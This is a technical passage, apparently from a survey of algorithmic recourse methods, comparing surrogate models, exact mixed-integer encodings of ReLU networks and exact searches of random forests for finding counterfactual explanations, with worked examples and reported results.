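Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse*, designed a boundary-fitted surrogate specifically for recourse. It works as follows:

1. Among the people in the available data whom the model approves, find the ten closest to the applicant by the sum of absolute changes. These are the prototypes.
2. Search the straight line from her to each prototype for a point where the decision switches, and keep the closest such point.
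3. Draw samples uniformly from a ball around it, with a radius of 5 per cent of the largest distance between any two people in the data, and query the model on each.
4. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the approved samples, and the same for the refused samples. (A covariance matrix records how far a cloud of points spreads in each direction.)
5. Choose the separating plane from these means and covariances alone.
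6. Search the plane for recourse, either with the closed formula or with AR.

The first two steps follow Vlassopoulos and colleagues, who need only one line search per prototype, however many features there are. They rejected the ball used in step 3 because the number of samples needed to fill a ball densely grows exponentially with the number of features. Bui and colleagues can use a ball without filling it densely because they only need to estimate a mean and a covariance matrix for each class. With 14 features, that is 119 numbers per class, and a thousand samples are enough to estimate them.

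They choose the plane by two quantities that they call coverage and validity. Neither is a success rate for a recourse method, as the words usually are in this field. (Poyiadzi and colleagues use "coverage" for yet another thing, the size of the region that a surrogate describes.) Write μ₊ and Σ₊ for the mean and covariance of the approved samples, μ₋ and Σ₋ for those of the refused ones, and let the surrogate approve x when w·x ≥ b. If each mean is on its correct side of the plane, then

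coverage = (w·μ₊ − b) / √(wᵀΣ₊w)

validity = (b − w·μ₋) / √(wᵀΣ₋w)

Coverage and validity are each the distance from a cloud's mean to the plane, divided by the cloud's spread perpendicular to the plane, or zero if the mean is on the wrong side. High coverage means that the surrogate approves most of what the model approves, and high validity means that it approves little of what the model refuses. Moving the plane towards one cloud lowers that cloud's measure and raises the other, so Bui and colleagues choose the plane that makes the smaller of the two as large as possible.

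They prove that this plane is the minimax probability machine, a classifier that Lanckriet and colleagues introduced in 2001. The connection is a bound from probability theory. If a cloud's mean is κ spreads from the plane, at most 1/(1 + κ²) of the cloud can be on the wrong side, whatever its shape. Maximising the smaller distance therefore minimises the worst possible error rate. The weights come from a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly:

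minimise √(wᵀΣ₊w) + √(wᵀΣ₋w) subject to w·(μ₊ − μ₋) = 1

Suppose there is one feature, on which the refused samples have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the approved samples have mean 6 and standard deviation 2. The best cut is at 2, which is two standard deviations from each mean, so at most 20 per cent of either group can be on the wrong side.

### Moving the plane into the favourable side

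A change that ends exactly on the boundary has no margin, so the applicant may still be refused if the surrogate is slightly wrong or if there is a model shift, a change in the model after she has received her advice. Bui and colleagues therefore move the plane towards the approved samples. They assume that the true covariance of the refused samples may differ from the estimate by up to ρ, and choose the plane that is best in the worst case. They prefer to measure this difference by the Fisher-Rao distance, in which case the method is equivalent to multiplying the refused spread by e^(ρ/2). In the one-feature example, ρ = 1 moves the cut from 2 to 2.71, and ρ = 10 moves it to 5.92.

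However large ρ is, the plane never passes the mean of the approved samples, which is 6 in the example. The ball's radius therefore limits the margin. If the boundary is flat and there are three features, that mean is only three-eighths of a radius beyond the boundary, and the fraction shrinks as features are added. This fits Bui and colleagues' finding that recourse required much larger changes on every dataset when they enlarged the ball. Validity in the ordinary sense rose on two of the real datasets but fell on the third, where the larger ball presumably included too much of the boundary's curvature.

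Other measures of the difference between covariances can tilt the plane as they shift it. In a two-feature counterexample, two of these measures lowered the surrogate's validity from 5 to 4.47 as ρ grew, while Fisher-Rao raised it to 10. But Fisher-Rao depends more on good covariance estimates, and with only 50 samples one of the simpler measures gave better recourse.

The shifted surrogate is still a plane, so AR can search it. Min-max methods such as ROAR instead build the worst case into the search for recourse, and they are harder to combine with whole-number steps.

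### What the location and the shift each contribute

Bui and colleagues tested their surrogates on small neural networks. On every dataset, the surrogates agreed with the network on more points around the person than LIME did at its default settings, and their coefficients changed less when the person's data changed slightly. The paper gives these results only as curves. The recourse results more clearly separate the benefit of sampling at the boundary from that of the shift, because they include a comparison with the unshifted boundary surrogate of Laugel and colleagues. In the table, AR searches each surrogate. Each cell gives the share of changes that flipped the current network, followed by the average sum of absolute changes.

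| Surrogate | German credit | Small-business loans | Student grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 14%, 0.44 | 9%, 4.76 | 46%, 3.38 |
| Laugel and colleagues | 24%, 0.36 | 19%, 5.48 | 49%, 3.16 |
| Bui and colleagues, ρ = 1 | 80%, 1.95 | 83%, 7.59 | 100%, 9.64 |

Sampling at the boundary added at most ten percentage points, not much more than the variation between runs. The large gain came with the new plane and its shift, which also made the changes 1.6 to 4.4 times as large as LIME's. Part of that increase is unavoidable, since most of LIME's smaller changes didn't work.

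To simulate model shift, the researchers trained 100 new networks on altered data, such as loans from later years. On average, 73, 50 and 95 per cent of the changes from the shifted plane still worked on the new networks for the three datasets, compared with 39, 5 and 42 per cent of those from LIME.

When all changes were allowed and the closed formula replaced AR, LIME did much better on the small-business loans. Its changes flipped the current network's decision 97 per cent of the time, with an average size of 0.81, while the shifted plane, now with ρ = 10, succeeded 100 per cent of the time with an average size of 1.72. On German credit, a gradient search on the network itself always succeeded, with an average size of 0.44, while the shifted plane succeeded 94 per cent of the time with an average size of 1.04. An applicant who wants the nearest counterfactual for today's model would therefore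 be better off with LIME on the small-business loans and the gradient search on German credit. The shifted plane's larger changes are worthwhile mainly if the model is going to change. On the small-business loans, they survived retraining 97 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for LIME's.

### The search that has to come first

Even a surrogate fitted at the nearest counterfactual can lead to a wrong answer, because the search may end somewhere else. In the network where income above 1 adds nothing, the applicant's nearest counterfactual is at income 1 and savings 2, a total change of 1.5, and the boundary has a corner there. If the analyst fits a plane to a small ball around this point and treats both sides of the corner alike, the plane gives income a weight of 0.62 for every 1 on savings. The smallest change that reaches this plane is to raise savings alone by 1.31, which leaves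 the real score at −0.69, short of the boundary.

The analyst doesn't need the plane just to find a counterfactual that works, because finding the starting point already means searching the real model, and a point just across the boundary is such a counterfactual. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) collects boundary points by binary search between pairs of people with opposite decisions and returns the one closest to the person, without fitting a plane. *ACE* (2025) also looks for the closest boundary point directly, using a flexible surrogate that it refines as it samples. The linear surrogate is still useful when the starting point breaks the applicant's action set, for instance by making her younger, because AR can then use the surrogate to look for a permitted change nearby. AR can also use it to produce a flipset, which a single boundary point can't provide.

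The starting point may also be on the wrong piece of the boundary. The closest of ten line crossings gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, but another piece may be closer in a direction that none of the lines takes. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) suggests that describing the boundary around a person may take several points in different directions. An analyst could fit a surrogate at each point and keep the smallest change that works on the real model, but this would take more queries. The closest piece may also not be the best target. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) points out that crossing a nearby boundary can lead into a region with few real examples of the desired class. Searching towards real approved applicants offers some protection against this, though the crossing may still be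 far from any of them.

Boundary-seeking samplers are now an established family of LIME variants, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists several. Another, BorderLIME, comes from *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a system that lets a bank prove cryptographically, without revealing its model, that it computed an explanation correctly. BorderLIME moves outwards from the person in fixed steps along a few random directions, stops in each when the decision flips, and runs LIME at the closest point it finds. It uses this search because GrowingSpheres would require too many model queries, each of which needs its own proof. BorderLIME's surrogates were at least as faithful as ordinary LIME's in the region around the person, but each proof took 4.85 minutes instead of 1.17.

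The experiments began with five directions, very few for credit data with 23 features. If the boundary were flat and every feature could vary freely, the best of five random directions would typically cross it at about four times the distance to the nearest point. Using more directions would give a closer crossing, but each one adds queries and proofs, and a closer piece of boundary could still lie between them however many are used.

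## The case for encoding a neural network as linear constraints

LIME, CLEAR and the boundary-fitted planes all work from samples of a network's output, so an analyst has to test the changes they produce on the real network. Someone who has the weights of a ReLU network can instead encode it exactly as a mixed-integer program and search it directly, so on this view there is no need to approximate it. The change that the solver returns flips the real decision, and no smaller permitted change does. If the solver reports that no permitted change flips the decision, that result is an infeasibility certificate for the real network. AR gives the same guarantees for linear models, but for networks they also depend on the solver's rounding errors staying small, which isn't always the case.

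### One on/off variable per unit

Write z for a unit's weighted sum and y = max(0, z) for its output. The sum is already linear, so only the bend at zero needs special treatment. Suppose that z always lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, and let δ be a variable that must be 0 (the unit is off) or 1 (it is on). Four inequalities describe the bend:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·δ
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

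If δ = 0, then y ≥ 0 and y ≤ u·δ force y to be 0, and y ≥ z means the sum z must be zero or less. If δ = 1, then y ≥ z and y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ) force y to equal z, and y ≥ 0 means z must be zero or more. In each case the remaining inequality holds because z is within its bounds. The program therefore permits exactly the combinations of sum and output that the unit can produce. Mohammadi and colleagues took this version from Tjeng and Tedrake, who proposed it in 2017 for verifying neural networks.

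The bounds must be correct. If an analyst sets u to 2 for a unit whose sum can reach 3, the program leaves out some real inputs, and it may miss the nearest counterfactual or wrongly report that there is none. Bounds that are too wide don't cause these errors, but they slow the solver down.

The analyst writes these inequalities for every unit, requires the final score to be at least zero, and minimises the distance from the applicant. She adds her action set much as she would with AR. A feature that can only rise needs one extra inequality. A categorical feature with k options becomes k on/off inputs that sum to 1. An ordered feature, such as education level, becomes a series of on/off inputs, each of which can be on only if the previous one is.

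### An applicant with no slope to follow

Suppose a network computes the score 2·max(0, x₁ − 1) + max(0, x₂ − 1) − 0.5 from two features, and an applicant has 0.9 on both. Both units output 0, so her score is −0.5 and the bank refuses her. The slope of the score stays zero until one of the features passes 1. Gradient descent therefore has no direction to move in, and LIME with a very narrow kernel gives zero coefficients, as it does for a forest.

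The program has two on/off variables and therefore four cases. The network is linear in each of them, so each is easy to solve:

| Unit on x₁ | Unit on x₂ | What approval requires | Smallest total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | impossible, the score is always −0.5 | none |
| on | off | x₁ ≥ 1.25 | 0.35 |
| off | on | x₂ ≥ 1.5 | 0.6 |
| on | on | 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3.5, with both at least 1 | 0.45 |

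The nearest counterfactual raises x₁ from 0.9 to 1.25 and leaves x₂ unchanged, a distance of 0.35. The network's behavior near the applicant's position gives no sign of this answer, but the program finds it because the constraints describe the whole network.

Larger networks have far too many cases to solve one at a time. As with AR, the solver eliminates most of them in bulk by first solving an easier problem.

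### The triangle relaxation

The natural easier problem lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. For a given sum z, the output can then be highest where u·δ and z − l·(1 − δ) are equal, which happens at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). The on/off variable disappears and leaves a single new inequality:

y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, this constraint describes a triangle. Its two lower sides are the unit's true output, and its upper side runs from y = 0 at z = l to y = u at z = u. No smaller convex shape contains the true output of a single unit. Ehlers published this relaxation in 2017, also for network verification.

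The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any value up to −l·u/(u − l). This maximum error is 0.75 for a unit with bounds of −1 and 3, and 0.133 for a unit with bounds of −0.2 and 0.4.

The relaxation can be useless as a substitute for the network, so inaccurate that even a badly fitted surrogate would seldom do worse. If the applicant's two features can range from 0 to 2, each unit's sum lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle allows each unit an output of 0.45 at her current position. The relaxed score is then 2·0.45 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.85, which counts as approval, so the nearest counterfactual under the relaxation is no change.

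Every input that the network approves also satisfies the relaxed constraints, though some inputs that it refuses may satisfy them too. So if the relaxed problem has no solution in some part of the input space, the network approves no input there, and the solver can discard that part without examining its cases. A fitted surrogate gives no such proof, because it can also refuse inputs that the network approves.

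The relaxation can also supply the bounds l and u for the exact encoding. The quickest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which takes the worst case for each input of a unit separately. Mohammadi and colleagues show its weakness with a network that has two inputs, each between −1 and 2. One unit adds the inputs, another computes the negative of their sum, and the output adds the two units together. With the ReLU step left out, the output is always 0. Interval arithmetic puts the first unit between −2 and 4 and the second between −4 and 2, so it puts the output between −6 and 6. This range is too wide because it allows the inputs to be high for one unit and low for the other at the same time. A linear program that includes the inputs as variables gives the correct bounds of 0 and 0.

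For a network with ReLUs, the linear program is built layer by layer. Once the triangles that approximate the ReLUs in one layer have been added, the program is solved twice for each unit in the next layer to find the largest and smallest possible sums of its inputs. These bounds determine the unit's triangle. Tighter bounds make smaller triangles, which give tighter bounds in later layers. The exact encoding would give even tighter bounds, but computing them would require the kind of search that the bounds are meant to shorten.

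### Searching close to the applicant first

The bounds also depend on how far the applicant may move. Within a distance of 0.1, neither of her features can exceed 1, so both units stay off. A unit whose upper bound is zero or less always outputs 0, and a unit whose lower bound is zero or more always outputs its sum. Neither kind of unit needs an on/off variable, and each unit fixed halves the number of possible cases.

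Mohammadi and colleagues exploit this with an exponential search. They look for a counterfactual at distances between 0 and a small number ε. If there is none, they move on to the next interval and double its upper end, and they continue until they find a counterfactual. They then narrow down its distance by repeatedly halving the last interval. With ε = 0.1, the search for the applicant goes as follows:

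- From 0 to 0.1, both units are off and the score is −0.5, so there is no counterfactual.
- From 0.1 to 0.2, neither unit's output can exceed 0.1. The score is at most 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.2, so again there is none.
- From 0.2 to 0.4, each output can reach 0.3 and the bounds would allow a score of 0.4. The solver now has to search, and it finds a counterfactual.

The bounds alone were enough to decide the first two intervals. The solver has more work to do on larger networks, but the search still begins where the most units are fixed and the triangles are smallest.

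### MACE and its running times

Karimi and colleagues had already built an exact search with a different method, MACE, which turns the network into a logical formula. Each ReLU becomes the statement "either y = z and z ≥ 0, or y = 0 and z < 0". MACE adds the condition that the distance is below some threshold and passes the formula to Z3, a general-purpose solver that either finds an input satisfying the formula or proves that none exists. The threshold starts at half the maximum distance, and MACE halves the remaining range after each answer. Seventeen calls are enough to find the distance to the nearest counterfactual with an error of at most 0.00001 times the maximum distance. The search returns a working counterfactual and a proved lower limit on the distance to any counterfactual.

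MACE works for any model and distance that a short program can compute, including decision trees and random forests. Neural networks were the slowest case in the 2020 experiments, because Z3 may have to explore both halves of every "either/or". The networks had two hidden layers of 10 units each. With distance measured by absolute changes and precision at its finest setting, the average search took 257 seconds on COMPAS, a bail dataset, 4,736 seconds on credit data, and 44,470 seconds, more than twelve hours, on the Adult census data. (The paper's text gives a maximum of three hours for networks, but its table contradicts this.) At a much coarser precision of 0.1, the Adult average was still over two hours. Random forests averaged less than two minutes in every setting.

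The benefit also varied between datasets. Karimi and colleagues compared MACE with the simplest alternative, finding the closest person in the dataset for whom the network makes a different decision. For networks on the Adult data, MACE's counterfactuals were 93 per cent closer on average, but only 3 per cent closer on COMPAS. COMPAS has five features, so for most of the best counterfactuals, the dataset presumably already contains someone similar.

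### Three algorithms with tighter bounds

Three of the four MACE researchers then worked with Mohammadi on faster methods for networks. All three of the algorithms they developed use the triangle relaxation to compute bounds:

- **MIP-SAT** keeps Z3 and the exponential search. In each interval it computes bounds first and removes the "either/or" for every unit that they fix.
- **MIP-EXP** replaces Z3 with Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver. In each interval it pushes the network's score towards the other decision and stops as soon as the decision flips. If even the best possible score doesn't flip it, the interval contains no counterfactual.
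- **MIP-OBJ** does without intervals and minimises the distance in a single program. Its bounds have to hold for the whole range of inputs, so they are looser.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the algorithms on the same three datasets, with 500 people in each setting and networks that again had two layers of 10 units. They used four distances: the number of features changed, the sum of absolute changes, the Euclidean distance and the largest single change. The three algorithms found counterfactuals about as near as MACE did, but ran much faster. The comparison leaves out people for whom MACE or MIP-SAT ran out of time, so it probably understates the improvement. With Euclidean distance on the Adult and credit data, the two algorithms that use Gurobi found counterfactuals where neither MACE nor MIP-SAT could.

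On networks of the same size, with twenty units, MIP-OBJ's exact search also found closer counterfactuals in less time than DiCE, a gradient-based method that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020. DiCE failed to find a counterfactual for 2 of the 500 people in the Adult data. The set-up suited DiCE, since it measured distance only by the sum of absolute changes and avoided the kinds of feature that DiCE doesn't support.

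This changed as the networks grew. Mohammadi and colleagues varied the width and depth and searched for counterfactuals for 50 people on each architecture. The methods based on Z3 could handle only the smaller networks. The mixed-integer programs scaled much better. On the larger credit and Adult datasets, their running times grew faster than DiCE's, but they still found much closer counterfactuals than DiCE did.

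The encoding can also produce a set of counterfactuals, like AR's flipset. After finding the first, the analyst adds a constraint that the next must be at least a chosen distance from it, and repeats this for later ones. In tests on COMPAS, sets of six were about as varied as DiCE's and much closer to the person. But each new counterfactual makes the next program harder to solve, and the speed advantage over DiCE disappeared with more input features.

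### When the solver's arithmetic fails

Mohammadi and colleagues claim perfect coverage, which their programs have in theory. But when they made the COMPAS networks deeper, MIP-OBJ returned valid counterfactuals for an average of 99.1 per cent of people and MIP-EXP for 93.7 per cent, less than DiCE's 96.4 per cent. No such failures occurred when they made the networks wider, or on the other two datasets. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the problem to numerical instability in the solver, which gets worse as the program gains variables that depend on one another through many layers. They add that the instability can also lengthen the distances, and they leave its analysis to future work. Running both programs and comparing the results gives some protection.

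Such errors can arise through the on/off variables. Solvers that work with rounded decimals accept a variable that is close to a whole number, say 0.00001 instead of 0. If a unit's upper bound is 10,000, the inequality y ≤ u·δ then allows a unit that should be off to output 0.1, and later layers can magnify this. With an upper bound of 10, the same rounding error allows an output of only 0.0001. Tight bounds therefore make the answer more accurate as well as quicker to find.

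Running the real network on a proposed change shows whether it flips the decision. There is no comparably simple way to check a solver's report that the applicant has no recourse, or that no closer counterfactual exists. Anyone relying on such a report should at least repeat the search with stricter tolerances or a different solver.

### Nearest but implausible

More recent work treats the exact program as a standard tool. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline on networks with 50 hidden units. On German credit data, the exact program always found a valid counterfactual, while the gradient method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found one for 84 per cent of people and ECCCo, a newer gradient method, for 79 per cent. On California housing data, the exact program's counterfactuals had an average distance of 0.02, compared with 0.08 for Wachter's method and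 0.35 for ECCCo.

On the German data, however, Wachter's method had a shorter average distance than the exact program, 0.40 against 1.69. No valid answer to a given problem can be closer than the optimum, so the two averages can't describe the same problem for the same people. Bilkhoo and colleagues point to the other methods' invalid answers, which they exclude from the averages. Excluding them may leave only the people who need small changes. The exact program also has to respect the coding of categorical and ordered features, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

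Their main concern is that the nearest counterfactual is often unrealistic. They scored each counterfactual by how well it fits in with the real examples of the desired class around it, from −1 for an outlier to 1 for a typical case. The exact program averaged 0.38 on the housing data and 0.50 on the German data. Karimi and colleagues had noticed a related problem with MACE, which at a fine precision can produce advice to change an account balance by only a few dollars. They blame the classifier, since the search only reveals how close its decision boundary is.

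CONFEX adds a condition to the exact program. It uses people with known outcomes, held out of training, to calculate how large the network's margin in favour of a decision must be for the decision to be reliable. The main version divides the input space into small regions and calculates a separate minimum margin for each. The counterfactual must meet the minimum for its region and also be close to the people in it. The regions form a decision tree, and the network's margin is a linear function of its final outputs, so both fit into the same mixed-integer program.

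At the settings that gave the best plausibility, the average score rose to 0.72 on the housing data and 1.00 on the German data. The changes also became larger, rising from 0.02 to 0.21 on the housing data and from 1.69 to 2.58 on the German data. An applicant would have to decide whether a more typical profile is worth the extra effort. With a surrogate, it would be hard to tell whether a larger change was needed for plausibility or resulted from an error in the approximation.

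Bilkhoo and colleagues also report that the nearest counterfactuals are unstable. On the housing data, altering a person's data moved the counterfactual by an average of four times its original distance from the person, compared with about 0.03 times for CONFEX. The contrast is partly due to the measure, which divides by the original distance, and that was only 0.02 for the exact program. By their formula, the alterations to the eight housing features could be as large as 0.35, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1, so the alteration was often much larger than the distance to the counterfactual.

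### Fewer features and wider guarantees

In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) ran the exact encoding on a larger collection of problems. They trained networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units on 21 datasets and explained 3,755 decisions on a laptop. They looked for a minimal set of features to change rather than the nearest counterfactual. Their method first lets every feature vary. It then fixes one feature at a time at the person's own value and uses the solver to check whether the decision can still flip. If it can, that feature stays fixed.

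No feature in the final set is superfluous, but the set depends on the order in which features are tested. In the earlier example, a search that tests x₁ first finds that x₂ alone can flip the decision. It then fixes x₁, which leaves a change of at least 0.6 to x₂, although a change of 0.35 to x₁ would have been enough. A smaller set may also exist.

Ignatiev and colleagues compared their method with DiCE, Wachter's method, and GrowingSpheres, the random search that Laugel and colleagues use to find a boundary point. They rechecked every answer on the network itself.

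| Method | Valid answers out of 3,755 | Average features changed | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact encoding | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.31 |
| DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.41 |
| GrowingSpheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 27.6 |
| Wachter's method | 3,357 | 20.1 | 4.2 |

Wachter's method minimises the size of the changes, not their number, so its result in the third column isn't a fair test. The slowest exact search took 28 seconds. DiCE matched the exact encoding on validity and changed fewer features in a fifth of cases. On the DNA dataset promoters, DiCE changed 4.2 features on average and the exact method changed 6.1, which shows how much larger a minimal set can be than the smallest one.

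The exact method's time includes a second stage, absent from DiCE, that works out which of the unchanged features must keep their values for the new decision to hold. The rest can take any value. In the example, raising x₁ to 1.25 gets the applicant approved whatever happens to x₂, because the unit on x₂ can only add to the score. AR's flipsets don't include this guarantee. For the networks, only 17 per cent of features were free to vary on average, and in 22 per cent of cases the guarantee covered only the single point. About a third of the points lay almost exactly on the decision boundary. When the solver moved each point further into the favourable side, by changing only the features it had already changed, the average share of free features rose to 22 per cent and the share of cases limited to a single point fell to 12 per cent.

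A repeat of the experiment used boosted trees, which add up the scores of many decision trees, with 50 trees per class. Like random forests, these models need a different encoding. The search for a minimal set took 0.8 seconds on average, or 2.1 seconds with the guarantee, and 58 per cent of features were free to vary. An attempt to list every counterfactual that changes the fewest possible features reached the five-minute limit for 428 of the 3,755 decisions. The completed lists had a median of 19 entries and a maximum of 17,697. When distance is the number of features changed, many counterfactuals are often tied for nearest.

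All these networks are small, with 20 to 50 hidden units in the main experiments. This may be enough for much tabular data. Karimi and colleagues found that networks with 100 units per layer were slightly less accurate on the Adult data than networks with 10. But the results don't show that exact search is practical for large networks, and Bilkhoo and colleagues expect their own method to struggle there. Justin and colleagues write that the relaxations can be weak and that solving the programs directly doesn't scale to the sizes used in practice. They point to later work that uses tighter relaxations to verify small networks exactly and to run faster, less complete checks on larger ones.

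### Which networks have an exact encoding

The encoding requires the network's weights, so an applicant or an outside auditor can't use it without the bank's cooperation.

The encoding also requires every step of the network to be piecewise linear (made up of straight pieces). ReLU units qualify, as does max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values. The network can still end in a sigmoid (the S-shaped curve of logistic regression) or a softmax, which turns several scores into probabilities that add up to 1, because the analyst can leave out that last step, as Bilkhoo and colleagues note. For a network with more than two possible decisions, Mohammadi and colleagues suggest adding a variable equal to the largest of the final scores.

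A sigmoid inside the network is different because later layers depend on its exact value. The analyst has to replace the curve with straight segments, so the program is exact only for the altered network. If the segments join points on the curve that are 1 apart, each unit's output is wrong by at most 0.012. Halving the spacing cuts this maximum error to 0.003 but doubles both the number of segments and the number of choices the solver has to make for each unit.

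These errors carry through to the score. In a network with one hidden layer of ten sigmoid units, each with a weight of 2 in the final sum, a spacing of 1 can make the score wrong by up to 0.24. The analyst can still bound the distance to the nearest counterfactual from above and below by solving the program twice. Requiring an approximate score of at least 0.24 gives a change that certainly works on the real network. Requiring only −0.24 gives a distance below which no counterfactual exists. Finer segments bring the two distances closer together. With several hidden layers, the errors from one layer feed into the next, so the analyst needs finer segments or has to accept a wider gap.

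## The case for searching a random forest's own regions

On this view, a random forest is the worst candidate for a linear surrogate, because its output is constant within box-shaped regions and so has no slope for a linear model to describe. Finding the nearest point in a box takes only one comparison per feature, so an analyst who has the trees can search the boxes directly, although the number of boxes can make this difficult.

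### Three trees and six boxes

Suppose a bank uses three trees with one split each. The first votes for approval if income is at least 3, the second if savings are at least 2, and the third if income is at least 5. The bank approves anyone who gets two votes. The thresholds divide the possible inputs into six boxes:

| Income | Savings below 2 | Savings 2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 0 votes, refused | 1 vote, refused |
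| From 3 to below 5 | 1 vote, refused | 2 votes, approved |
| 5 or more | 2 votes, approved | 3 votes, approved |

An applicant with income 2.9 and savings 1.9 gets no votes. If she raises each by 0.1, she gets two. The absolute changes sum to 0.2, compared with 2.1 and 2.2 for the other two approving boxes.

A linear search under the same distance changes only the feature with the largest weight. A surrogate fitted to the number of votes on samples spread evenly around her gives income the larger weight, because income has two thresholds and savings only one. But raising income alone doesn't get her approved until it reaches 5, a distance of 2.1, which is more than ten times the minimum. Raising savings alone never gets her approved. The nearest counterfactual depends on an interaction that a linear model can't represent, in which passing the first income threshold adds the deciding vote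 only if savings have passed theirs.

The example is a weaker objection to linear search under Euclidean distance. The search then changes both features in proportion to their weights, which are nearly equal if the samples are close to her, so it at least moves in the right direction.

### The nearest point of a box

A box sets a lower limit a and an upper limit b for each feature. If the applicant's value x is between them, it stays as it is. Otherwise it moves to the closer limit. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests*, write this as the median of a, b and x. The distance to the box, by the sum of absolute changes, is

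Σ [max(a − x, 0) + max(x − b, 0)]

where the sum runs over the features and at most one of the two terms is positive for each. The same point of the box is also nearest by Euclidean distance and by the largest single change, although a different box may then be the nearest one.

Features that change only in whole steps cause much less trouble here than with a linear model, because the features don't affect one another inside a box. The analyst can take the nearest permitted value of each feature in turn, and no other combination in that box is closer. If a feature can't change, the analyst can skip every box whose limits exclude its present value.

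A single tree has one box per leaf, and the analyst can check them all. In a forest, each box is the overlap of one leaf from every tree, so T trees with L leaves each could have up to L to the power T boxes. The three trees above have eight combinations of leaves, two of which are impossible because income can't be both below 3 and at least 5. In larger forests, most combinations are impossible. Even so, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted over a million boxes in forests with only a few fully grown trees.

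### One program for all the trees

Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, search all the boxes without listing them. Their mixed-integer program, OCEAN, traces the path of the altered data through every tree at once:

- **Path:** every node has a flow between 0 and 1. The flow is 1 at the top of the tree, and each node divides its flow between its two branches.
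- **Direction:** for each tree and each depth, an on/off variable chooses left or right. All the flow at that depth must go the chosen way, so exactly one leaf receives it.
- **Position:** the thresholds cut a feature's range into stretches. A variable for each stretch records how much of it the feature's value fills, and no stretch can be fuller than the one before it.
- **Decision:** the solver multiplies each leaf's score by its flow and adds up the results, which must favour approval.

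The direction variables keep the program small. A tree of depth 5 can have 32 leaves but needs only five on/off variables, so 100 such trees need 500. Earlier programs had one on/off variable for every leaf and more for the feature values. Parmentier and Vidal prove that the flows are then whole numbers without further on/off variables.

The position variables keep the trees consistent with one another. If income in the example runs from 0 to 10, its stretches are 0 to 3, 3 to 5, and 5 to 10. Taking the approving branch of the third tree requires the stretch from 3 to 5 to be full, while taking the refusing branch of the first tree requires it to be empty, so the program never combines those two leaves.

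As in the encoding of a ReLU network, everything in the list is linear except the on/off variables, and the program is exact up to the solver's rounding. The action set can be added as further constraints. Parmentier and Vidal fix some features, let others only increase, and allow rules that link several features. An increase in a feature can also be weighted differently from a decrease.

OCEAN was tested in 2021 on eight datasets, with 20 people from each and forests of 100 trees of depth at most 5. It took between 0.5 and 3 seconds on average. MACE took 16 to 41 seconds on four of the datasets and exceeded a 15-minute limit on the rest. With 500 trees, OCEAN still finished within two minutes. Much of its speed comes from its sparse constraints. For the Adult census data, they had 18,330 non-zero entries, compared with 163,605 in an earlier mixed-integer program. With trees of depth 8, the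 figures were about 128,000 and 3.2 million.

The speed of exact search matters partly because a quick heuristic can do much worse. Parmentier and Vidal compared OCEAN with feature tweaking, a method Tolomei and colleagues published in 2017. Feature tweaking looks for a favourable leaf in one tree at a time, changes the person's data just enough to reach it, and checks whether the whole forest changes its decision. Its changes were between 1.4 and 31.7 times as large as necessary, and on two datasets it found none that worked. It would also miss the smaller change in the three-tree example, because no single tree tests both features and the only successful tweak is to raise income to 5.

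OCEAN was slower in later measurements. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, ran it on ten datasets with forests of the same size and found median times of 6 to 62 seconds. They included the time to build the program, which earlier papers usually left out, and set much stricter numerical tolerances.

Their own method, CPCF, uses constraint programming, which handles variables with a limited set of values and doesn't require linear constraints. It replaces each numerical feature with the number of the interval that contains it. This doesn't change the forest's predictions, because values in the same interval take the same branches in every tree. A table gives the cost of each interval, as in AR. CPCF's median times ranged from 1.4 to 12 seconds. Most of its speed advantage came from building its program faster, since the two methods took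 similar times to solve theirs.

These times are for forests that average their trees' scores. When each tree casts a whole vote, as in the example, a solver for logical formulas was fastest. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* recommends matching the method to the type of forest in the same way.

### Boxes in empty parts of the data

A forest assigns a decision to every box, including boxes far from anyone in the training data. Those decisions are more or less arbitrary, and an exact search will use one if its box is close. Parmentier and Vidal guard against this with an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random until each record is alone. Unusual records end up alone after only a few splits, so a short path suggests an outlier.

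They train the isolation forest on people in the favourable class and add its trees to OCEAN, with the same kinds of path and position variables. One more linear constraint requires the average path length to meet a cut-off. They set the cut-off so that 10 per cent of the training data would count as outliers.

On credit card data, adding the constraint raised the share of OCEAN's answers that met this standard from none to all, but it also raised their average distance from the original input from 0.03 to 0.56. On German credit data, the average distance rose from 0.09 to 1.13. On two other datasets, every answer was already plausible without the constraint, and the distance didn't change. Solving took roughly twice as long with the constraint, but never more than 4.4 seconds on average.

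Parmentier and Vidal argue that this is not a trade-off, because a misleading target may not help anyone reach a goal. Their argument is fair if the applicant wants to become someone who can repay the loan. If she only wants this forest to approve her, the implausible change works just as well and is smaller. The results also depend on how plausibility is measured. Using a corrected path length and people from both classes, Khouna, Emine and colleagues rated 70 per cent of the unconstrained answers on the credit card data as plausible.

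### Searching only the boxes that contain people

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada doubt that any exhaustive search can cope with the forests used in practice, which may have hundreds or thousands of trees with as many leaves each. Their method, LIRE (for "live region" search), ignores every box that doesn't contain a real person:

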